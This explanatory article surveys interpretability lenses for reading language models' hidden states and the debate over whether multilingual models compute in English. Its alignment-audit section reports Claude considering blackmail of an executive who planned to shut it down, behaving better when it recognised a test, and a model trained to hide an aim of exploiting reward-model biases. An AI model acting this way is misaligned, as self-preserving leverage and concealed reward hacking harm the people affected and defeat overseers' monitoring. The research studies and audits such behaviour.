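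"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" gives two reasons for the logit lens's failures. First, the later layers may add a vector whose average is far from zero, so leaving it out produces a state unlike any that the unembedding normally receives. The tuned lens corrects for this with the constant $b_\ell$. Second, middle layers use different coordinates from the last one. In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4, and even without them the pattern of variation in the hidden states drifted steadily with depth. The tuned lens corrects for this drift with the matrix $M_\ell$.

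### How Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens

Training a tuned lens takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues trained each lens for 250 steps, starting from the identity matrix, and a full set took under an hour on eight GPUs. They evaluated the lenses on 16.4 million tokens of other text. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in models with up to 20 billion parameters, and it had much less bias. A set of lenses trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA.

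Since the researchers trained the lens to match the model's output, its good predictions don't show that it uses the same information as the model. They tested this by searching for the direction in the hidden state whose removal most changed the lens's output, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

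In a second test, the researchers replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text, and compared how the lens's and the model's probabilities shifted. The shifts agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer of Pythia 160M. These tests make it less likely that the tuned lens mostly exploits correlations. But they concern its overall predictions, so they don't show that a particular word on its list corresponds to a step in the model's computation.

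Changing the lens can reverse a finding. Belrose and colleagues define an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the lens's top word stops changing. They expected examples that Pythia 12B learned later in training to have greater prediction depth. When the task was to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, the correlation between prediction depth and how late an example was learned was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. With the same model and examples, a researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that predictions for late-learned examples settle in earlier layers. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

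The tuned lens also helped detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to make the model ignore its task. An outlier detector that used the lens's predictions from every layer was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector, which measured how unusual the middle-layer hidden states were without turning them into word predictions, did worse on only one of the nine. So the word predictions may have added little.

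### What the Jacobian lens finds in Claude

Predicting a model's output does little to show a researcher how the model reached it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt for which Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" before 58%, then "Mars" and "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order. In the last few layers, all three lenses agreed on the next token.

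The researchers repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that did not appear in the prompt or as the next token. A lens scored well if it ranked the concept highly at any layer. The Jacobian lens scored best on all six sets, though it was only slightly ahead of the logit lens on two, including the two-step factual questions. The tuned lens came last, and it almost never ranked the concept highly on two sets where the next token was a period or a line break. The Jacobian lens beat both other lenses even when the researchers fitted it on ten prompts instead of a thousand.

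On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for a concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either the logit or the tuned lens. The method itself partly explains this difference, because the Jacobian measures effects on later states. A more demanding test is whether replacing one concept with another changes the answer to the one that fits the new concept.

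To run that test, Gurnee and colleagues gave each token $w$ a lens vector $v_w$, the corresponding row of $W_UJ_\ell$. For two tokens $s$ and $t$, they found the coefficients $c_s$ and $c_t$ that best described the hidden state as a combination of $v_s$ and $v_t$. Exchanging the two coefficients gives

$$h'=h+(c_s-c_t)(v_t-v_s).$$

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens's list at middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" at every position changed the top answer from 8 to 6.

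On 50 two-step questions like this one, the swap made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This supports the interpretation that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. It also makes it less likely that the swap changes the answer directly, which could happen if the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8".

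Lens vectors describe only a small part of each hidden state. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues estimated a direction for the intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it. They split this direction into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens-vector part usually explained about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from changing the lens-vector part in later layers, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

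Gurnee and colleagues argue from these and other experiments that Claude has something like a global workspace, a term from a theory of human consciousness for information that many processes can use at once. The swaps are good evidence for the narrower claim that the model uses some of these directions as intermediate results. However, the size of a swap depends on the choice of weights. For example, if $h$ and $v_s$ are both (1, 0) and $v_t$ is (0, 1), then $c_s-c_t$ is 1. Adding (1, 0) to both lens vectors leaves $v_t-v_s$ the same but reduces $c_s-c_t$ to 0.5. Adding the same vector to every unembedding row can have this effect without changing any word list or output, so researchers should report how they centered the unembedding before comparing the strengths of swaps.

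A word can also appear in the lens's list without affecting how the model does the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lists at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. The language was decodable in all four tasks, but only the first two depended on the part of the model's state that the lens found.

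### Use in alignment audits

Anthropic's researchers also use the Jacobian lens to look for reasoning that a model doesn't put into words. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed words including "leverage" and "threat". It also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized the situation as a test.

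Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors of 28 tokens related to testing and ran the model 180 times. The share of runs in which it stated that the scenario was a test dropped from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13. Recognizing the test therefore seems to have contributed to the model's good behavior, but it can't have been the only reason, since the model still refused in 93% of the runs. The 28 tokens include "fak", "fict", "artific" and "experi", because the lens has a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary, and some tokens are only pieces of words.

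In another audit, the choice of lens determined whether researchers found signs of a model's hidden aim. Earlier researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in its reward system and to hide this aim. On ordinary requests, such as a multiplication problem, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" or "bias" among its top 25 words. It showed neither word in a version of the model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word even in the model with the hidden aim. However, the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know the aim would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

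Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the Jacobian lens sufficient for monitoring. A model could carry out a well-practiced behavior without using the directions that the lens detects. Some of the lists it produces make no sense, and a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The lens also finds almost nothing in the first third of the model. The researchers can't tell whether those layers contain no concepts of this kind or whether the average derivative is unreliable so far from the output.

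### The reported failure on GPT-2

A hobbyist's comparison on GPT-2 seems at first to contradict the results on Claude. It scored each lens on 60 prompts by how highly the lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. The Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens at none of 11 layers in GPT-2 small and at one of 23 in GPT-2 medium, by a negligible margin. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the median rank was in the thousands for the Jacobian lens and never worse than 43 for the logit lens.

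When Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on Claude, the Jacobian lens was the worst at predicting the next token, which agrees with the GPT-2 results. Through most of the layers, it was also further from the model's output than the logit lens was. The Jacobian lens isn't meant to predict the next token, and they don't consider this a defect, because a lens that returns "red" early is better at prediction but worse at showing "Mars".

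A second score on GPT-2 was closer to the Jacobian lens's purpose. It measured the log probability that each lens gave to the tokens up to five positions ahead. The Jacobian lens again did worse, by about 8 to 9 nats in the small model, which means that it gave those tokens thousands of times less probability. This is good evidence against using it to forecast text in GPT-2. But the words that a state disposes the model to say may not come next, and many of the tokens that do are commas and function words. The test also didn't check for unstated intermediate concepts, so it doesn't show whether the lens would find "spider" in GPT-2.

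The same comparison showed that a lens can score well by favoring common tokens regardless of the prompt. The offset in GPT-2's final normalization adds a constant to each token's logit, and these constants had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting them at the earliest layer worsened the median rank from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens was still ahead, but much of its apparent success at that layer came from this preference for common tokens.

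Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text when fitting the Jacobian lens also improved its average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408. Massive activations at those positions are a likely reason. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from leaving out the first several positions on Claude, so the best way to fit the lens may differ between models.

Evidence from larger open models is more favorable. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer accepts that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens for finding intermediate results, but expects false positives and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. On some prompts in Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. In those cases, swapping the intermediate concept gives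 weaker evidence for two separate steps, because both words could depend on a shared direction, such as a "Frenchness" direction for France and Paris.

The review also attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to including later positions. Versions that used only the current position were just slightly better than the logit lens. This makes sense for facts that the model recalls before it needs them. After "Michael Jordan", the word "basketball" is unlikely to come next but may well come later, so a lens based only on the next token could easily miss it.

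### Which directions survive averaging

The average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found a clear difference in four open language models, and worked out which directions the averaging favors. For a direction $v$ of length one, they write

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

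The magnitude $a(v)$ is the average size of the change in later states after a small change along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau(v)$ and the context coherence $\rho_c(v)$ are both between 0 and 1. Lag coherence is high if the change points in the same direction at different later token positions, and context coherence is high if the effect is similar in different texts.

For example, suppose a small change along $v$ always has an effect of size 2, so $a(v)=2$. If the effect is (2, 0) in half the texts and (−2, 0) in the other half, the average is zero and the lens doesn't respond to this direction, even though it matters in every text. If the effect is (2, 0) in half the texts and (0, 2) in the other half, the average is (1, 1), which has a length of about 1.41, so $\rho_c(v)$ is about 0.71.

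The equation follows from the definitions because the denominators cancel. It is useful for predicting what a Jacobian lens will and won't show. A document's topic affects many later words in a similar way, so it should have high lag coherence, while the part of speech of the next word changes quickly and should have low lag coherence. This would help explain why the lens often returns a text's topic and seldom its grammar. Under the theory, a direction can also have a large effect while accounting for very little of the variation in hidden states, as Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude.

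Ostrow and colleagues tested the predictions on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. Three hidden variables generated each sequence, and the researchers controlled how long each variable lasted, how quickly it rotated through its values and how much its meaning depended on context. When the researchers varied duration or rotation, the average Jacobian ranked the variables in the predicted order in almost every run. The results were noisier when they varied context dependence, and the trained transformers treated a completely context-dependent variable as much more consistent than the theory predicted. Nobody has yet shown that the three factors predict which words appear in a large model's lists.

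The theory also bears on how different the Jacobian lens really is from a fitted linear map. If hidden states had a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative would equal the slope of the best least-squares fit,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right]=\mathrm{Cov}(f,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

where $f$ is the final state. Yan and colleagues (2026) explain the lens in this way. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few entries that are much larger than the rest. The different lists from the tuned and Jacobian lenses don't settle the question, because the tuned lens minimizes KL divergence instead of squared error and also has a constant. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from that constant, which is the same for every input.

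Gurnee and colleagues tried fitting the lens on other text without a meaningful improvement, though the language of the text can affect a lens. Ostrow and colleagues propose changing the average by giving each later position a weight that oscillates with distance, so that the lens emphasizes information that changes at the matching rate. In their small transformers, this picked out the rapidly rotating variables that the ordinary lens ranked low.

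### Concepts without a token of their own

All three lenses can return only single tokens. The model may represent a concept clearly, but a lens can't return its name if the tokenizer splits it. For example, a lens on Llama 3 can rank 578 because the number is one token. Qwen 2 splits it into digits, so a lens can rank only 5, 7 and 8. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. A lens on a model with single-digit tokens could not have listed any of these numbers, even if the model had computed them in the same way.

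Words and phrases that span several tokens also lack their own lens vectors. In one audit of Claude, the idea of a prompt injection appeared as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and the person reading the lens output had to combine them. Adding the vectors for the separate tokens doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" have the same sum. The missing vectors may also explain some failed swaps. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 192 trials, they got the expected answer in 76. Number words appeared most weakly in the lens and swapped poorly. The model may handle small numbers without using these lens vectors, or its own vectors for numbers may not match those of the number tokens.

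Gurnee and colleagues proposed two remedies. Their template lens computes vectors for a fixed list of phrases, and their oracle lens trains additional models to describe a hidden state in free text. LatentLens, a method for image patches, compares hidden states with stored hidden states from text instead of using the unembedding.

The Concept Lens, from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), is an extension that needs less compute. In one example, the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the model has to identify a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". In Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth. The Concept Lens takes tokens like this from the Jacobian lens's list and treats each as the possible first token of a phrase. It then gives the model each token with the original prompt and has it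 complete the phrase, which produces candidates such as "black hole".

The second step finds a vector for each candidate. The model receives a fixed prompt that tells it to remember the concept $C$, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The researchers save the hidden states $h_t$ in this unrelated sentence, subtract the average state $\mu_t$ for each position, and combine them:

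$$v_C=\sum_t\alpha_t\,(h_t-\mu_t).$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ sum to one and come from a separate calibration on single-token words. If the vector comes from a different layer, the method first converts it to the layer under study. It then ranks each concept by the cosine similarity between $n(J_\ell v_C)$ and $n(J_\ell h_\ell)$, and ranks ordinary tokens on the same scale.

Gong and colleagues checked these vectors on 500 words that are normally single tokens. They split each word into two tokens, such as "air" and "port" for "airport", and compared the vector computed from the pieces with the lens vectors of whole words. The closest match was the correct word in 98.0–99.8% of cases across five models, compared with at most 66.8% when they used the first piece's lens vector alone or averaged those of both pieces. The method can therefore recover much the same direction from a nonstandard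 split, at least for common words that the model can recognize from their parts.

They also tested the full method on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 2,400 prompts, each hinting at a concept without naming it. A prompt counted as a success if the concept reached the top ten at any of the middle layers they had selected beforehand.

| Method | Average success | Success if the correct concept is among the candidates |
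|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens | 36.6% | 80.2–98.8% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 54.5% | 81.8–95.9% |
| Template lens | 21.7% | 67.5–80.8% |

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) designed the R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens, to work better on early layers. The last column shows that most of the Concept Lens's failures occur because it never proposes the right phrase. The template lens has the same problem, since its list of 38,400 phrases contained only 25.7% of the correct concepts. When the correct concept was available, the two methods performed similarly in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 83.3% for the Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens and 80.8% for the template lens.

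The first step sees the original prompt, so the model could generate a suitable phrase from the text even if the hidden state didn't contain it. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the phrase correctly in 89.9% of cases. The ranking step is supposed to guard against this. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and changed only the hidden state, the ranking shifted to the concept that matched the new state.

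They also swapped concepts between paired prompts. The other prompt's answer entered the top ten and the original answer left it in 15.7–59.4% of trials, depending on the model and the lens. With the template lens, this happened in 1.4–9.8% of trials, and with random directions in at most 1.6%. These figures are not comparable with the 54–70% on Claude, because that test counted a swap as successful if the new answer ranked first, even if the old one stayed in the top ten.

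In one example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to two versions of a puzzle, that Noor was the youngest. The Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" first for the version that contained a contradiction and favored "youngest person" for the consistent one. A single-token lens could at best have shown "contradiction", without indicating what contradicted what. But the prompts in the main test establish only which concept a person would use to reach the answer. If the lens doesn't find "black hole" when the answer is "event horizon", it may have missed the concept, or the model may have reached the answer without representing a black hole as a separate step.

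## Do multilingual models think in English?

When a language model continues a French or Chinese text, a lens on its middle layers often returns English words. One explanation is that the model works in English internally and translates its answer at the end. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) links this internal use of English to models' weaker performance and cultural biases in other languages. But a lens expresses every hidden state as tokens, so the English words may come from the lens as well as from the model.

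The best-known early evidence concerns Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave the model short tasks with a known one-word answer, such as translating a word from French to Chinese. At each layer they used the logit lens to add up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the answer in a given language,

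$$s(\text{language})=\sum_{t\,\in\,\mathrm{Start}(w)}p_t,$$

where $w$ is the answer in that language. In the middle layers the English word often scored higher than the Chinese one, although neither the question nor the answer was in English.

This result has more than one interpretation. Schut and colleagues distinguish an English-centered space, a language-neutral space, and a separate space for each input language. They take the Llama 2 results as evidence for a language-neutral space and their own results as evidence for an English-centered one.

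### English words in the middle layers

Schut and colleagues studied whole sentences instead of single words. They had each of four models write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens before the model produced the word. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil" appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not. In general, nouns and verbs appeared in English first much more often than grammatical words did.

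For Mandarin, the share of words with an English stage was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four. Some matches in European languages are ambiguous because the word is spelled the same in English, like "water" in Dutch.

The language of the words that the logit lens returns also seems to depend on the training data. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai et al., 2025) applied the lens to three models as they translated words from English to Chinese. English dominated in Llama 3.1 8B until the last layers, while Chinese dominated most layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Chinese. In Aya 23 8B, English was strongest, but Japanese words also appeared in layers 20 to 27. The Japanese words are more informative, because English and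 Chinese could appear just because they were the source and target languages. Chinese-LLaMA-2 also has about 20,000 extra tokens in its vocabulary, so the lens can return more Chinese words than it could for Llama 2. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from training and how much from the tokenizer.

The Jacobian lens also produced English words when Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the middle layers of a model processing a Chinese prompt, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the intermediate computation takes place in English.

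The same reasoning would imply that Qwen3.5-2B needed Chinese to continue one of the best-known sentences in English, which is hard to believe. He and colleagues applied the logit lens to the model as it processed the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, "It was the best of times, it was". At the second "it", the top word in layer 18 was 最差, Chinese for "worst", so the model seems to have anticipated "the worst of times".

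### Three readings of the same hidden state

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested whether the language a model appears to think in depends on the method used to read its hidden states. They compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model on the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. They ranked the models by accuracy on a multilingual question-answering test, where Llama 2 7B scored 27.7% and the Swiss model Apertus 8B scored 53.1%.

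For ordinary text, the researchers used each lens to generate short continuations from a middle layer and had a separate program identify their language. The Gaussian mixture model doesn't produce words. For each layer, the researchers collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language and summarized each language's states by a mean $\mu_k$ and a set of variances $\Sigma_k$. The estimated probability that a new state $h$ belongs to language $k$ is then

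$$q(k\mid h)=\frac{\mathcal N(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \mathcal N(h;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the density of a normal distribution. The probability is high if $h$ fits the cluster of language $k$ much better than the other clusters.

The logit lens found more English than the tuned lens or the mixture model, which both gave more probability to the language of the prompt. The gap between the logit lens and the mixture model was widest between 50% and 75% of the way through the network, especially in models with moderate multilingual ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the logit lens still found a lot of English in those layers, while the mixture model already favored the prompt's language. In Apertus, both methods found little English in the late layers.

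Multilingual training also made a difference when the researchers repeated the word-translation test using only the logit lens, without English as a source or target. Llama 2 still gave English words a relatively high probability, Aya 23 a lower one, and Apertus the lowest. But a model's place in this ranking didn't predict all of its results. In Llama 2 and Aya 23, the mixture model's confidence fell sharply in the early layers and later recovered, whereas in OLMo 2, also mainly an English model, it stayed high in almost all layers. When the mixture model assigned an Apertus state to the wrong language, that language was almost never English.

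Bayazit and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus saved during training. The mixture model and the logit lens seldom identified the same dominant language at any stage. Changing the subject of the questions had only a small effect, and so did instruction tuning, which the researchers had expected to increase the amount of English.

A small example shows how one state could produce all three results. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state represents the concept of water and the second marks the text as French. In a French text about water, the state is (1, 1). The unembedding rows are (3, 0) for "water" and (1, 1) for "eau".

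The logit lens gives "water" a score of 3 and "eau" a score of 2, so it returns the English word. If the remaining layers multiply the French entry by 4, the final state is (1, 4), the scores are 3 and 5, and the model outputs "eau". A tuned lens learns this multiplication and also returns "eau". The mixture model classifies the state as French, because states from English texts have a second entry near 0. Normalization would rescale the two scores without changing their order. The concept in the first entry belongs to neither language, and the logit lens returns "water" only because the row for "water" gives that entry more weight.

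Each method also has its own bias. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, which pulls it towards the output language and could hide any English stage. The mixture model learns its clusters from the input language, so it may detect the script or how the tokenizer splits the text. It could classify a state as French even if the model had represented the meaning in English. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right because nobody has independent knowledge of a hidden state's language.

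### Fitting a lens on Chinese text

A fitted lens also depends on the text used to fit it. Gurnee et al. used a thousand texts resembling pretraining data, which for most models is largely English. To test the effect of language alone, He et al. fitted separate Jacobian lenses on English and Chinese web text and applied both to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. They call this dependence on the fitting text "corpus conditionality."

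For Ministral-3-8B, an open model from the French company Mistral, they fitted two lenses per language, each on a different set of 100 texts. The table gives the share of prompts on which two lenses returned different top tokens.

| Lenses compared on Ministral-3-8B | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
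| English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

Random variation between sets of texts therefore explains little of the disagreement between the English and Chinese lenses. On Qwen3.5-9B, the two lenses disagreed on 51–80% of prompts, depending on the layer. English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87%, even though the two languages share a script and the researchers had left out related words with similar spellings. The disagreement also appears without Jacobians. English and Chinese lenses fitted by ridge regression, which are closer to the tuned lens, disagreed on 24–94% of prompts.

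Two different top tokens can still be in the same language, so He and colleagues also counted scripts. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the English lens returned mostly Latin script across the layers and the Chinese lens mostly Chinese characters. This split was less common when they fitted each lens on 300 texts instead of 100, although the overall disagreement hardly changed. The split might be rarer still with 1,000 texts, but they didn't test that.

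The averaging of derivatives offers a possible explanation. Let $x$ measure how strongly a state represents London, and let $z$ be 1 in a Chinese text and 0 in an English one. Suppose the later layers compute

$$\text{logit of "London"}=x(1-z),\qquad \text{logit of "伦敦"}=xz.$$

The derivatives with respect to $x$ are $1-z$ and $z$. They average 1 and 0 over English text, and 0 and 1 over Chinese text. The derivatives with respect to $z$ are $-x$ and $x$, which average to zero if $x$ does. On a Chinese prompt with $x=1$, the English lens therefore gives "London" a score of 1 and "伦敦" a score of 0, while the Chinese lens gives the reverse. The model outputs "伦敦". In this example, the English lens returns an English word because it averages over contexts where the concept leads to English output, and $x$ itself isn't specific to any language. He and colleagues didn't test whether this happens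 in Qwen or Ministral.

### What "London" and "伦敦" have in common

One of their examples closely matches this calculation. A Chinese prompt states that the capital of China is Beijing and then asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned "伦敦" from the same hidden state.

To find out whether the two answers have anything in common, He and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism. It splits the unembedding row of each token $w$ into

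$$u_w=\mu+\sum_i a_{w,i}\,d_i+r_w.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, the vectors $d_i$ are directions shared by all tokens, and $r_w$ is the remainder. The researchers call these directions features and learn them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each row from a limited number of features. For Ministral, each row could use at most 256 of the 131,072 features.

If $n$ is the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding, the token's score becomes

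$$u_w\cdot n=\mu\cdot n+\sum_i a_{w,i}\,(d_i\cdot n)+r_w\cdot n.$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. For example, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on the last layer of Qwen3.5-2B put "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The features contributed 20.43 of this and the remainder −0.06, and the features that contributed most concerned software defects. Adding the same vector to every unembedding row changes only $\mu$, so these contributions don't have the arbitrary shift that single logits have.

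The split is useful only if the remainder is small. Across six models, the features alone favored the correct token and came within 50% of the true logit difference in 72–81% of comparisons, 9 to 17 percentage points better than the best simpler method for each model. Replacing Ministral's whole unembedding with the reconstructed version left the top token unchanged in 90% of test states, but for one small Gemma model the figure was only 33%.

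In the London example, the same feature contributed most to both words. At that layer of Qwen, the two lenses returned different top tokens on 51% of prompts but had the same dominant feature on 75%. The 75% includes prompts where both lenses returned the same word. Among all cases where they returned different words, the dominant feature was the same in 44% on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral.

The English and Chinese lenses had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 when all contributions were compared, not just the largest. The similarity was 0.98–0.99 for two lenses fitted on the same language in Ministral and below 0.10 for unrelated concepts. The lenses therefore agree on meaning more often than on words, though less so in earlier layers. At layer 21 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had the same dominant feature on only 26–28% of prompts.

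The shared feature comes from the unembedding, where "London" and "伦敦" may have similar rows because they mean the same thing, so it doesn't show that Qwen used a language-neutral idea of London at layer 26. Another training run can also produce different features and divide the same score differently. He and colleagues propose activation patching to test whether the model relies on what the two readings share.

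### Steering and shared facts

In steering experiments, researchers change a model's hidden states and observe what it writes, so the result doesn't depend on decoding those states into tokens. Schut and colleagues built a set of 72 target words, each with ten sentences and ten open-ended prompts in five languages. They computed a topic vector from the difference between hidden states for contrasting sets of sentences, such as sentences about love and about hate. They added this vector to the model's hidden states, along with another vector that encouraged the intended output language. A trial counted as a success if the generated sentence contained the target word and was coherent.

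Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that a universal space would make vectors from all languages work about equally well. But English vectors could also work best in a universal space if every language's vector is the same concept direction plus some error. Models have seen far more English than Dutch, so the English vector may have the smallest error and therefore work best even in a Dutch sentence. Averaging the vectors from the other four languages would test this. If their errors are independent, the average should come closer to the English vector's success rate than they do individually.

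Vectors for the same topic in different languages had fairly high cosine similarity, which also suggests that the languages share part of the representation. Schut and colleagues tested this idea on capital cities. If the state for "the capital of Canada" is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, a mixture of the Dutch and English states would be

$$\alpha h_{\text{Dutch}}+(1-\alpha)h_{\text{English}}=f_{\text{Ottawa}}+\alpha\,l_{\text{Dutch}}+(1-\alpha)\,l_{\text{English}}.$$

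The fact stays the same for every $\alpha$, and only the language changes. As predicted, the models answered correctly about as often as in the two original languages. They also tended to answer in English, which suggests that the selection of output language favors English.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports similar evidence for shared content. Under the logit lens, Llama 3's hidden states for Chinese text, arithmetic and code were often closest to English tokens. Interventions on one type of input also predictably changed the output for another, which shows that the model uses the shared space. The label "English" comes from the lens, so these results don't show that the space itself is English.

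### When the output language becomes fixed

Activation patching can separate the choice of language from the content. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) selected sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the last position of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a prompt with a different sentence. If both patches have the same effect, the state has transferred something other than the sentence's content.

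In Gemma 3 4B, patching had little effect before layer 15 when the successful prompt asked for English and the other asked for a different language. The researchers scored outputs on a 100-point scale by their character and word overlap with the correct English translation. Patching raised the score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 points at layer 16. At layer 16, a state from a different sentence raised it by the same amount, so the patch had switched the output to English without transferring the sentence.

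Content began to transfer one layer later. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, patching in the state from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With a state from a different question, accuracy stayed near chance, at about 26%. The same order appeared in two other models, although the change was more gradual in Llama.

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific non-English language |
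|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer describe the early switch as an English default. The patch alone doesn't establish this, because the source prompt asked for English. It shows that the state can carry this request by layer 16, but not that English is already present when the model translates into Chinese. The contrast with other target languages is better evidence. In Gemma, patches towards Chinese, Hindi or Russian mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24, and even then they changed the language in at most 44% of cases, compared with 68–94% for English. However, the early group also includes other high-resource languages in Latin script.

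Logit lens results may also support the idea that Gemma defaults to English. While it translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the end. But the source text was English, so some of this probability may reflect the input. Translating from Chinese into Nynorsk would be a better test.

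Qian and Scherrer would have missed the switch if they had relied only on sparse autoencoders. Adding the average difference between successful and unsuccessful states put most outputs into English. They then used sparse autoencoders to break Gemma's hidden states into features and selected three to seven that appeared to represent the relevant languages. Adding or removing those features left the share of English at its original 0–5%. They got the same result on Qwen, where the autoencoders reconstructed the states less accurately.

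### English or Latin script

Some of what looks like English may be a preference for the Latin alphabet. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to convert words from one script to another without translating them. When Llama 2 13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" before the final characters. Together they spell "kaduva", the Malayalam word in Latin letters. Similar Latin pieces appeared when the target script was Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek.

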